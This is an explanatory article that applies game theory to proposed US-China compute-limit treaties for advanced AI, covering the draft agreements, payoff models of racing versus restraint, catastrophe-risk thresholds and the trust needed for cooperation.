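# Game-Theoretic Stability of International AI Treaties under Uncertainty about State Preferences and Catastrophic Risk

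## Compute agreements between states and what it means for one to be stable

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit or pause the use of computing power to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). At the start of December 2026 no such agreement was in force. Researchers have drafted several, most of them centred on the United States and China, where most of the leading AI development takes place. The drafters want to prevent a catastrophe, by which they usually mean people losing control of AI systems more capable than humans. Some also include wars over AI or its use by terrorists.

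There is no world government to force states to keep a compute agreement, so a state will keep one only while doing so serves it better than breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when that is true.

### What the proposals would limit

Drafters focus on computing power, or "compute", because inspectors can find it, whereas they have no similar way to detect a better algorithm. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a supply chain with few firms. The proposals measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips perform.

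Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture wrote an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which sets two limits. States would ban any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems that took between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. Miotti expected both limits to come down as algorithms became more efficient, so the draft requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. It leaves verification largely to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate. That agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

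In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It keeps the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute the ban would allow. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because algorithms would keep improving under a cap on training, the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

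The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, and each would check the other largely with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues want every other country to join because they estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the two countries alone perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They propose to bring in reluctant states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where those fail. The halt might last decades. They do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once, and they set out stages for reaching it. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI and some risk that inspections leak secrets.

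A third proposal is *AI 2040 Plan A*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group known for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The group describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises its terms. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gave further terms in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Each country would regulate its own companies while the others could check the results, and every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip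 supply chain would eventually take part. The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent.

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow while the agreement lasts. Kokotajlo acknowledged that if the deal broke down, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, quotes the scenario's remedy: China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapses, each owner will destroy its machines rather than let the rival seize them.

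The AI Futures Project also considered a complete stop, which it calls Plan S and which resembles the 2025 draft. It prefers Plan A largely because it doubts that a deal between the United States and China would last, and it wants to use the years of cooperation to develop AI slowly and study its safety. Anyone who expects the deal to last has reason to prefer the complete stop. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, since it gives much detail on making computing power visible to governments but no procedure for deciding what to do with what they see.

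### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on very little. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The leaders differed more in their public positions, with Xi calling for safeguards and Trump resisting curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

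US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

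None of these steps limits anyone's computing power. The pressure for a limit comes mostly from the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the government use the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in September and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. They also report critics' objection that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms.

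### The basic game

The simplest model has two states, A and B, and gives each a single choice. A state can restrain, which means that it keeps within the agreed limit, or it can race, which means that it develops AI as fast as possible. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a state, all things considered, and four letters cover the possible outcomes:

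| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets C, B gets C | A gets S, B gets T |
| **A races** | A gets T, B gets S | A gets R, B gets R |

A state's payoff is C under mutual restraint, R under mutual racing, T when it races alone, and S when it restrains alone. Gan uses the same letters, but standard game theory notation uses R for the reward of mutual cooperation and P for the punishment of mutual defection.

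An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no state gains by changing its own choice alone. To find the equilibria, we compare C with T for each state if its rival restrains, and S with R if its rival races. The results determine which of four games the states are playing. The first row below comes from an example by Gan, in arbitrary units, and the other rows change only T, only R, or both.

| Game | Ordering | T, C, R, S | Equilibria |
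|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | 3.2, 2.5, 1.0, 0.6 | both race |
| Stag hunt | C > T > R > S | 2.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.6 | both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | 3.2, 2.5, 0.3, 0.6 | one races while the other restrains |
| Restraint always best | C > T > S > R | 2.0, 2.5, 0.3, 0.6 | both restrain |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by restraining if its rival restrains, and 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by restraining if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both restrained.

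The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A state in this game doesn't want to exploit a rival's restraint, since mutual restraint pays it 2.5 and racing alone pays 2.0. It races only if it expects the other to race. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In this game a mutual race is so dangerous that a state would rather restrain alone than join it, but each would prefer to race while the other restrains. In the last game a state restrains even when its rival races, so an agreement does little beyond reassuring everyone.

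For the stag hunt and the last game, only the comparisons of C with T and of R with S matter, and the table gives one common full ordering. The stag hunt and chicken also have an equilibrium in which each state chooses at random with fixed probabilities, but this matters little for treaties.

All four orderings place C above R, so both states would rather restrain together than race together, but this does not always hold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game about AI development in which, in the letters used here, T = 2.4, R = 2, C = 1 and S = 0.6 in each round, an ordering game theorists call deadlock. Two players who both cut corners do better in every round than two who are both careful, so they would have nothing to agree on if the accumulated risk of losing everything did not change the totals. Which game two states face depends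 heavily on how likely a catastrophe is when neither, one or both of them race.

The two states may also have different preferences, such as those of a prisoner's dilemma for one and a stag hunt for the other. Gan's model assumes a prisoner's dilemma for both states, which makes it a hard test for an agreement but leaves the other cases unexamined.

### What "stable" can mean

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party prefers to join it and to keep it, even with no outside enforcer. Gan takes this standard from Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties. An agreement can meet either of these two requirements without meeting the other.

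A state decides whether to join an agreement by comparing it with having none. In Gan's game, one country proposes a level of monitoring and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both in an open race with payoff R, so a country accepts only if its payoff from the agreement, C, minus its share of the cost of monitoring, is at least R. A state decides whether to comply by comparing C with what it could expect from a breakout, a secret or sudden advance meant to win a lead before the others can respond.

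In a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring, both states would sign an agreement, because each gets 2.5 if both comply and only 1.0 if both race. Both would then cheat, because a state that cheats while the other complies gets 3.2. States may also refuse to sign an agreement they would comply with. In one of Gan's cases, the monitoring that would make cheating unprofitable is so expensive that each country would be left with about 0.7, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

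An agreement that states want to join and keep may still break at the first shock, such as an accident, a change of government, or a false report that a rival has cheated. The definition of equilibrium covers only what a state gains by departing from the expected choices, not what happens after a mistake. Gan's model leaves out false alarms, because every finding of cheating in it is true. The AI Futures Project plans for collapse, citing the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after thirty years. Its scheme for destroying data centres is meant to leave the world no more dangerous after a collapse than it was before the deal. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 could help more modestly, by giving a government a way to ask about an alarming event before it reacts.

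States still face a coordination problem. When mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, the payoffs do not guarantee that states will reach the better one. Gan shows that the right amount of monitoring can make mutual restraint an equilibrium in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, because a country that expects its rival to race gets R by racing and only S by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result in a model of two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. The danger grows with the distance between the leading firm's capability and a steadily rising level of safety. For an intermediate range of danger, both unrestrained racing and a pattern of pacing are equilibria. The firms in the model maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition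 between the United States and China.

A claim that a compute agreement "would be stable" may refer to any of these properties. Most formal results concern joining and complying, where the mathematics is best developed. Much of the public argument over Plan A concerns collapse.

### What states do not know

The game above assumes that both states know all the payoffs. Real governments lack that knowledge in several ways, which call for different remedies.

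A state's type is its private preferences, which other states can only estimate. If state A restrains because it believes state B has stag-hunt preferences, but B has prisoner's dilemma preferences, A gets S, the payoff for restraining while the other state races. Public statements do little to resolve this uncertainty. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is consistent with a government that would restrain if others did, but a government that intended to race could make the same call in the hope of slowing its rival.

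Governments are also uncertain about each other's capabilities, such as how many chips the other side has, how good its unreleased models are, and how quickly it could advance if it tried. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Inspection can reduce uncertainty about capabilities because chips and data centres are physical, but inspectors cannot examine a government's intentions in the same way.

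Uncertainty about the danger itself is different because neither side knows the answer. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they chose their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a cautious guess. Estimates of the overall risk also vary. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. Kokotajlo gives roughly 15 percent for a total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A, while Gan's main calculations use a scenario that puts the risk at 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed. Even if two states trusted each other completely and inspected everything, they might still not know whether their agreed limit was low enough.

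These uncertainties can also make each other worse. A government that thinks AI is nearly harmless will value a lead more than one that expects disaster, even if both have the same ultimate goals. A rival that sees it apparently eager to race may be unable to tell whether it is aggressive or just optimistic about the risk. The difference matters because new evidence about the danger might change an optimist's mind but would do little to move a government that wanted the lead at any risk.

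## How the risk of catastrophe changes a state's incentive to race

Fear of a catastrophe can make racing alone worse for a state than mutual restraint, and it can also make a mutual race worse than restraining alone. Either effect may occur without the other, so greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into any of the other three games.

### What goes into the payoffs

Gan builds the four payoffs from what a state values, what its choices cost and how likely a catastrophe is. Y is the value a state puts on surviving, leaving aside any strategic advantage. Z is the further value of strategic control, meaning the dominance that the most advanced AI would bring. When neither side pulls ahead, a state holds only a share of that control, written χ (the Greek letter chi), and the two states' shares add up to 1. Racing costs c and pausing costs d, which is smaller. A catastrophe destroys both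 Y and Z, and its probability is p0, p1 or p2, depending on whether no state, one state or two states race. The payoffs are then:

- C = (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d
- T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − p1)Y − d

When only one state races, it gets all of Z if the world survives, and the other gets none. If both states restrain or both race, each gets its share.

In Gan's baseline, Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 1/2, c = 0.8, d = 0.2 and p0 = 0.1. Mutual restraint therefore pays 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other three payoffs depend on p1 and p2, and changing only those two numbers produces all four games:

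| p1 | p2 | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Restraint always best |

The last three rows use Gan's formulas with higher risks. With these values, a state no longer gains from racing alone once p1 exceeds 0.34. Once p2 exceeds (1.4 + p1)/3, which is about 0.53 when p1 is 0.2, a state prefers restraint even if its rival races.

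Rearranging the formulas shows what a state weighs in each case. It answers restraint with restraint when

(p1 − p0)Y + (c − d) ≥ [(1 − p1) − χ(1 − p0)]Z.

The left side is the extra danger to its survival plus the money it saves by pausing, and the right side is the extra control it can expect from racing alone. It answers racing with restraint when

(p2 − p1)Y + (c − d) ≥ (1 − p2)χZ.

The risk of catastrophe gives a state a reason to restrain itself only to the extent that its own racing would add to that risk. Suppose a government thinks that a pause would still leave a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps because someone outside the agreement would carry on. With p0 = 0.3, p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.5, C falls to 1.9 while T stays at 2.2, and the stag hunt in the second row becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Pessimism about AI does not make a government cooperate if it thinks the agreement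 would reduce the risk only slightly.

Which game the states face depends on what they value as well as on the risks. In the baseline, a state values control four times as much as everything else about surviving. If we swap the two numbers, so that Y = 4 and Z = 1, and keep the risks of the first row, the payoffs become C = 3.85, T = 3.2, S = 3.0 and R = 1.9. Restraint is then best whatever the other state does, whereas the same risks gave a prisoner's dilemma in the baseline. Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the baseline is an illustration and does not show which game the United States and China are in.

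If racing alone is risky enough, even a very large prize does not make it better than restraint. With p0 = 0.1 and equal shares, a restraining state's expected share of control is 45 percent (0.9 × 1/2). If p1 is 0.55 or more, a lone racer has at most a 45 percent chance of surviving to enjoy full control, so racing alone is no better than restraint, however large Z is.

The 75 percent scenario that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project is more dangerous than any row of the table. In Gan's simulation, that figure applies when only the leading country races. It rises to 80 percent when the rival races too, and falls to 27 percent when both first pause for a year and continue their safety research. With the baseline values, these figures give C = 1.99, T = 0.45, S = 0.05 and R = −0.20. The simulation fits the game only loosely, because development resumes after the pause, but a government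 that believed these figures would have no reason to race. Governments that race presumably believe the risk is much lower.

### Small risks of very large losses

Many officials who take the danger seriously would estimate the risk of catastrophe at a few percent or less. Suppose mutual restraint carries no risk (p0 = 0), and keep Z = 4 and the baseline costs. The table shows how much a state must value survival before it no longer gains from racing alone.

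| p1 | Y must reach | As a multiple of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 136 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 1,396 | 349 |

At a risk of 1 percent, the first condition above becomes 0.01Y + 0.6 ≥ 0.49 × 4, which holds when Y is at least 136. Each time the risk falls by a factor of ten, the value of survival must rise about tenfold to have the same effect. The state weighs the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss, and the product of a very small number and a very large one can be almost any size.

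Two governments that agree on a 1 percent risk may therefore be in different games. One that regards a catastrophe as the end of everything it cares about could easily value survival at more than 34 times dominance over its rival. Another might see being dominated as nearly as bad as destruction, and a 1 percent risk would barely affect its decision. No one can measure this kind of risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent, yet at these stakes that difference determines whether the state races. If a government placed no upper limit on the loss, any probability above zero would stop it from racing, but assuming an unlimited loss creates other problems.

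A small risk can also turn a prisoner's dilemma directly into a game in which restraint is always best. If one racer creates a 1 percent risk and two create a 2 percent risk, both conditions switch at exactly Y = 136, with no stag hunt in between. If the second racer adds no danger, a state with Y above 136 would restrain if its rival did, but would always join a race already under way, because joining would not increase the risk. How much danger the second racer adds depends on facts about AI, such as whether a catastrophe comes from whoever finishes first or from any careless developer, and most published models assume an answer.

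### The first race model, and RAND's

The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Less obviously, the danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's progress. The model has no treaty, and it assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. This assumption limits how much the fear of disaster can make rivals hold back.

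*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model that focuses on the choice to hold back. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country will develop AGI first and receive V1, while the other receives a smaller amount, V2. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either country accelerates, both lose k, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

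A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so its expected gain before the cost k is (0.5 − x)(V1 − V2). If this gain exceeds k, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If k is larger, it is a stag hunt. For example, if V1 = 10, V2 = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 6. If k = 2, a country that accelerates alone can expect 6.4, so both accelerate. If k = 3, it can expect only 5.4, so a country that trusts its rival to stay at the baseline pace will stay there too. Since x cannot be less than zero, a cost greater than half of V1 − V2 rules out the prisoner's dilemma.

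In this model, once one country has accelerated, both bear k in full, and the second does no further harm by following. In Gan's terms, p2 equals p1. The model therefore never produces Chicken or a game in which restraint is always best. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and acknowledge that the game would change if the risk grew when both countries accelerated. That change would favour restraint, because each country would have a reason to hold back even after the other had accelerated.

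The RAND researchers also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with probability q, and until it does, both countries earn interim returns from their existing AI. Let r1 be the return to each country when both keep to the baseline, r2 the return to a country that accelerates alone, and r3 the return to each when both accelerate. If each country must choose one pace for good, mutual baseline development is an equilibrium when

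[q/(1 − q)] × [(0.5 − x)(V1 − V2) − k] < r1 − r2.

These returns can outweigh the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that q = 0.1, r1 = 1.0 and r2 = 1.2. The countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives, so accelerating alone earns 1.8 more over that period. In the single-round game with k = 3, the risk of catastrophe outweighed the benefit of racing for first place by only 0.6, so a country that would have held back in that game now accelerates.

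Countries can do better if they respond to each other. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Cooperation lasts when

k + [(1 − q)/q](r1 − r3) > q(0.5 − x)(V1 − V2) + (1 − q)(r2 − r3).

With r3 = 0.8 and k = 2, cooperating is worth 15 and breaking away 11.8, although the single-round game with the same k was a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI is 90 percent likely to arrive in the next round, breaking away is worth slightly more than cooperating, about 6.3 against 6.1, because there is little chance of later rounds in which to punish it. On these numbers, the threat of retaliation is least effective when AGI is closest. The model also assumes that both countries see the risks and benefits identically, which leaves out much of what makes real agreements hard.

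### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be rational for a state to pause the development of superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: at W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 it makes no difference who wins. An uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states L, which may be greater than 1. (The paper writes C for this cost.)

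A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a state that pauses and later wins has none. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys. It is higher than the median forecasts of human extinction, which are often around 5 percent, because it also includes permanent loss of control and similar outcomes. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers surveyed, between 38 and 51 percent gave such disasters at least a 10 percent chance.

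Two further quantities decide who wins. The capability gap, Δ, measures the leader's advantage, and σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). For two equal states with σ = 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

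The choice is easiest to follow at W = 1. By racing alone, a state raises its chance of winning by about 32 percentage points. It also takes on a 12 percent chance (82 percent of 15) of turning a win into a disaster, which costs it the win and L besides. The two sides balance when 0.32 = 0.12 × (1 + L), which puts L at about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing would cut the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, and it takes an L of about 8.9 to make that worthwhile. For each state there is thus one threshold at which it will pause with a pausing rival and a higher one at which it will pause regardless:

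| L needed for (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Equal states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader to pause if laggard pauses | 1.6 | any L |
| Leader to pause even if laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard to pause if leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard to pause even if leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds" that differ in which outcomes are stable. Equally capable states are in Preemption when L is below 1.6, and the only equilibrium is for both to race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, and both pause. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. With a gap of 0.2 and L between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to ruin its victory, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope of winning.

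A smaller prize or a less predictable contest makes a moratorium easier. For equal states, reducing the prize W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, and doubling the unpredictability σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the equations, σ represents luck in the race. The researchers present it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their model, so it does not cover the case in which nobody succeeds.

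They also write that the temptation to race peaks when the two states are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time and the balance between them would survive. The formulas partly support both claims. A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium at the lowest L when the states are equal, since any gap gives the laggard a stronger reason to cheat. But a mutual race also remains an equilibrium up to a higher L between equal states than between unequal ones, so the outcome near parity depends more on what each state expects the other to do.

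Finally, the paper argues that the perceived value of L is rising, citing public letters since 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit and the founding of government AI safety institutes. In one American poll, 61 percent of respondents said that AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence shows that more people worry, but it doesn't measure L, which is the size of the loss compared with the value of winning. Governments may have come to see both the loss and the value of winning as larger. The polls also come mainly from the United States, and for a moratorium to work, the Chinese government must also perceive a high enough L.

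### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Much of the public debate is about whether states want to race regardless of what their rivals do, or race only because they fear them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, took the first view in 2024, arguing that a lead of months might be permanent and that states could too easily break out of any treaty.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same assumption, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a technology able to overwhelm a great power's military would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A rival that learned of the project might attack before it was finished. And whoever controlled a successful system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones,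 so an American victory would probably end American democracy. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, a state would restrain if it thought the chance that its rival would too was greater than one in nine.

The point in dispute is built into those illustrative numbers. The dangers of a race put C above R, but C is also above R in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt needs C above T as well. Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough to put it there, but in Gan's baseline a 20 percent risk is not enough, because the threshold is 34 percent. Their case is better than that comparison suggests, because Gan's formulas leave out the risk of being attacked and the damage to democracy,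 which also make racing alone less attractive. The argument about democracy is the weaker of the two, because the damage lowers the value of victory for a nation but perhaps not for the few leaders who would hold the power.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which a government would race despite fearing extinction. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. Its decision depends on what it expects China to do, and inspections could change that expectation. An agreement that brought its estimate for China below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

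A post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with an explicit threshold. Winning is worth +V, losing −V, and mutual restraint 0. If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a probability p of doom, which is worth −D to everyone. Racing alone has an expected value of (1 − p)V − pD, which is positive only when p is below V/(V + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt at any risk above 10 percent. The post is a reply to people such as Hunter Ash, who argued that the risk would have to be "well north of 50%" before restraint made sense. In this model, the threshold is above 50 percent only if doom is less bad than winning is good.

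In the post's model, the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is. Fear of losing makes a state unwilling to hold back alone, but it gives the state no reason to break an agreement the rival is keeping. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. If fear were their only motive, the two governments would be in a stag hunt, and reliable inspections could allow both to stop. The commentary adds that the prize is, in theory, the world, which is a motive to race even against a rival known to have stopped. In Gan's baseline, a state facing a 50 percent risk would race alone only if it valued control at least 20 times as much as survival.

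The fear of losing does matter in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a larger W makes each state more inclined to race against a pausing rival. The results differ because mutual restraint in the post freezes the contest, so nobody wins or loses, whereas in their model a pause only makes the contest safe. One side still wins at the end, so a state may lose everything by keeping the agreement. A compute agreement that left both sides free to race when it ended would resemble their model. One that settled in advance how the states would share control of the resulting AI would be closer to the post, and states would be less tempted to break it at the same level of risk.

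Martin and Kelly (November 2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each of the two states. By the formulas above, this holds for governments that consider the danger high or value survival far more than dominance. Babic and Wong (2026) also call the competition a stag hunt, but because of the gains from trade and from avoiding military misjudgements. Those gains may be real and still be little evidence of whether either state would keep to a limit on computing power.

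### Does greater danger only lower the limit?

One objection to all these models is that they give a state only two choices. Governments that came to see AI as more dangerous might agree on a lower limit, and each would then be tempted to exceed that limit just as it would have been tempted to exceed the higher one.

A simple model with a sliding scale supports this. Let x be how far a state develops its AI and y how far its rival does, and let the state's payoff be

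2x + (x − y) − (h/2)(x + y)².

The first term is the direct benefit of AI, the second is the power that comes from being ahead, and the third is the expected damage, which both states suffer and which grows with the danger h. Doubling the danger has the following effect:

| | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best limit for both | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Payoff if both keep it | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Payoff from the most profitable violation | 2.5 | 1.25 |
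| Payoff if neither accepts a limit | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The limit and every payoff fall by half, so the payoffs keep the same order and the states still face a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma persists for a fairly general reason. At the best common limit, a little more development by both states would bring each as much harm as benefit. If only one state goes a little further, it keeps the whole benefit and takes the lead, while its rival bears part of the harm.

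The objection is no longer persuasive when states cannot take a little more risk for a little more power. Roussel and colleagues attribute their Trust and Subversion worlds to two changes they made to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They replaced a sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and they allowed a catastrophe to be worse than defeat by a rival. Katzke and Futerman likewise assume that superintelligence would bring a sudden leap in military power. If power and danger arrive together in one large step, a government has to accept both or neither, and it will accept neither if the danger is great enough.

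It also fails if even the first step over the limit is dangerous enough. Suppose the damage in the example were h(x + y), so that every step did the same harm. The best limit would be zero once h passed 1, and a lone violator would gain 3 − h from each step. With h between 1 and 3, the states would want a complete ban but still be tempted to break it. They would no longer be tempted once h passed 3.

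A real compute agreement would probably face both situations. A training run of twice the permitted size might add very little danger, particularly if the limit was a cautious guess like the 10²⁴ FLOP in the 2025 draft, so a government could want the extra capability even if it greatly feared superintelligence. A secret project to build superintelligence is closer to the single large step, and fear of catastrophe could make a government hold back voluntarily. Small violations would still need monitoring, because enough of them in succession would bring a state to the same dangerous level.

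## When states do not know each other's intentions

A government deciding whether to keep a compute agreement does not know its rival's type, so it cannot be sure which game it is playing. Game theorists model this by having each state assign a probability to each type its rival might be. In equilibrium, each type makes its best choice given those probabilities and what the rival's types do.

### How much trust restraint requires

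Let q be the probability, in state A's judgement, that B will restrain. By restraining, A can expect qC + (1 − q)S. By racing, it can expect qT + (1 − q)R. If A has stag-hunt preferences, it does at least as well by restraining when

q ≥ (R − S)/[(R − S) + (C − T)].

A loses R − S by restraining while B races, and C − T by racing while B restrains. The stag hunt in the previous section had T = 2.2, C = 2.5, R = 0.7 and S = 0.4. Both differences are 0.3, so A will restrain only if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to do so. A state with prisoner's dilemma preferences has no such threshold, because it would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

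The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave a verbal version of this formula in a classic article on mistrust between states. He argued that a state is more likely to cooperate when it loses little by being exploited (a higher S), gains little by exploiting others (a lower T), gains much from mutual cooperation (a higher C) and suffers much from mutual conflict (a lower R). Each of these changes lowers the threshold. Jervis added that cooperation is also more likely when a state expects the other side to cooperate, which corresponds to a higher q.

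A government's estimate of the danger affects the threshold too. With Gan's baseline values, the trust a state needs varies with the risks it assigns to one racer (p1) and two racers (p2):

| p1 | p2 | C − T | R − S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% |

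Two governments that want the same things may therefore need very different amounts of trust to choose restraint. The government in the top row thinks racing alone is almost as good as mutual restraint, so a modest doubt about its rival is enough to make it race.

The formula depends on how B will behave, whatever its goals. B may prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race because it doubts that A will show restraint. Each state therefore has to allow for the other's doubt.

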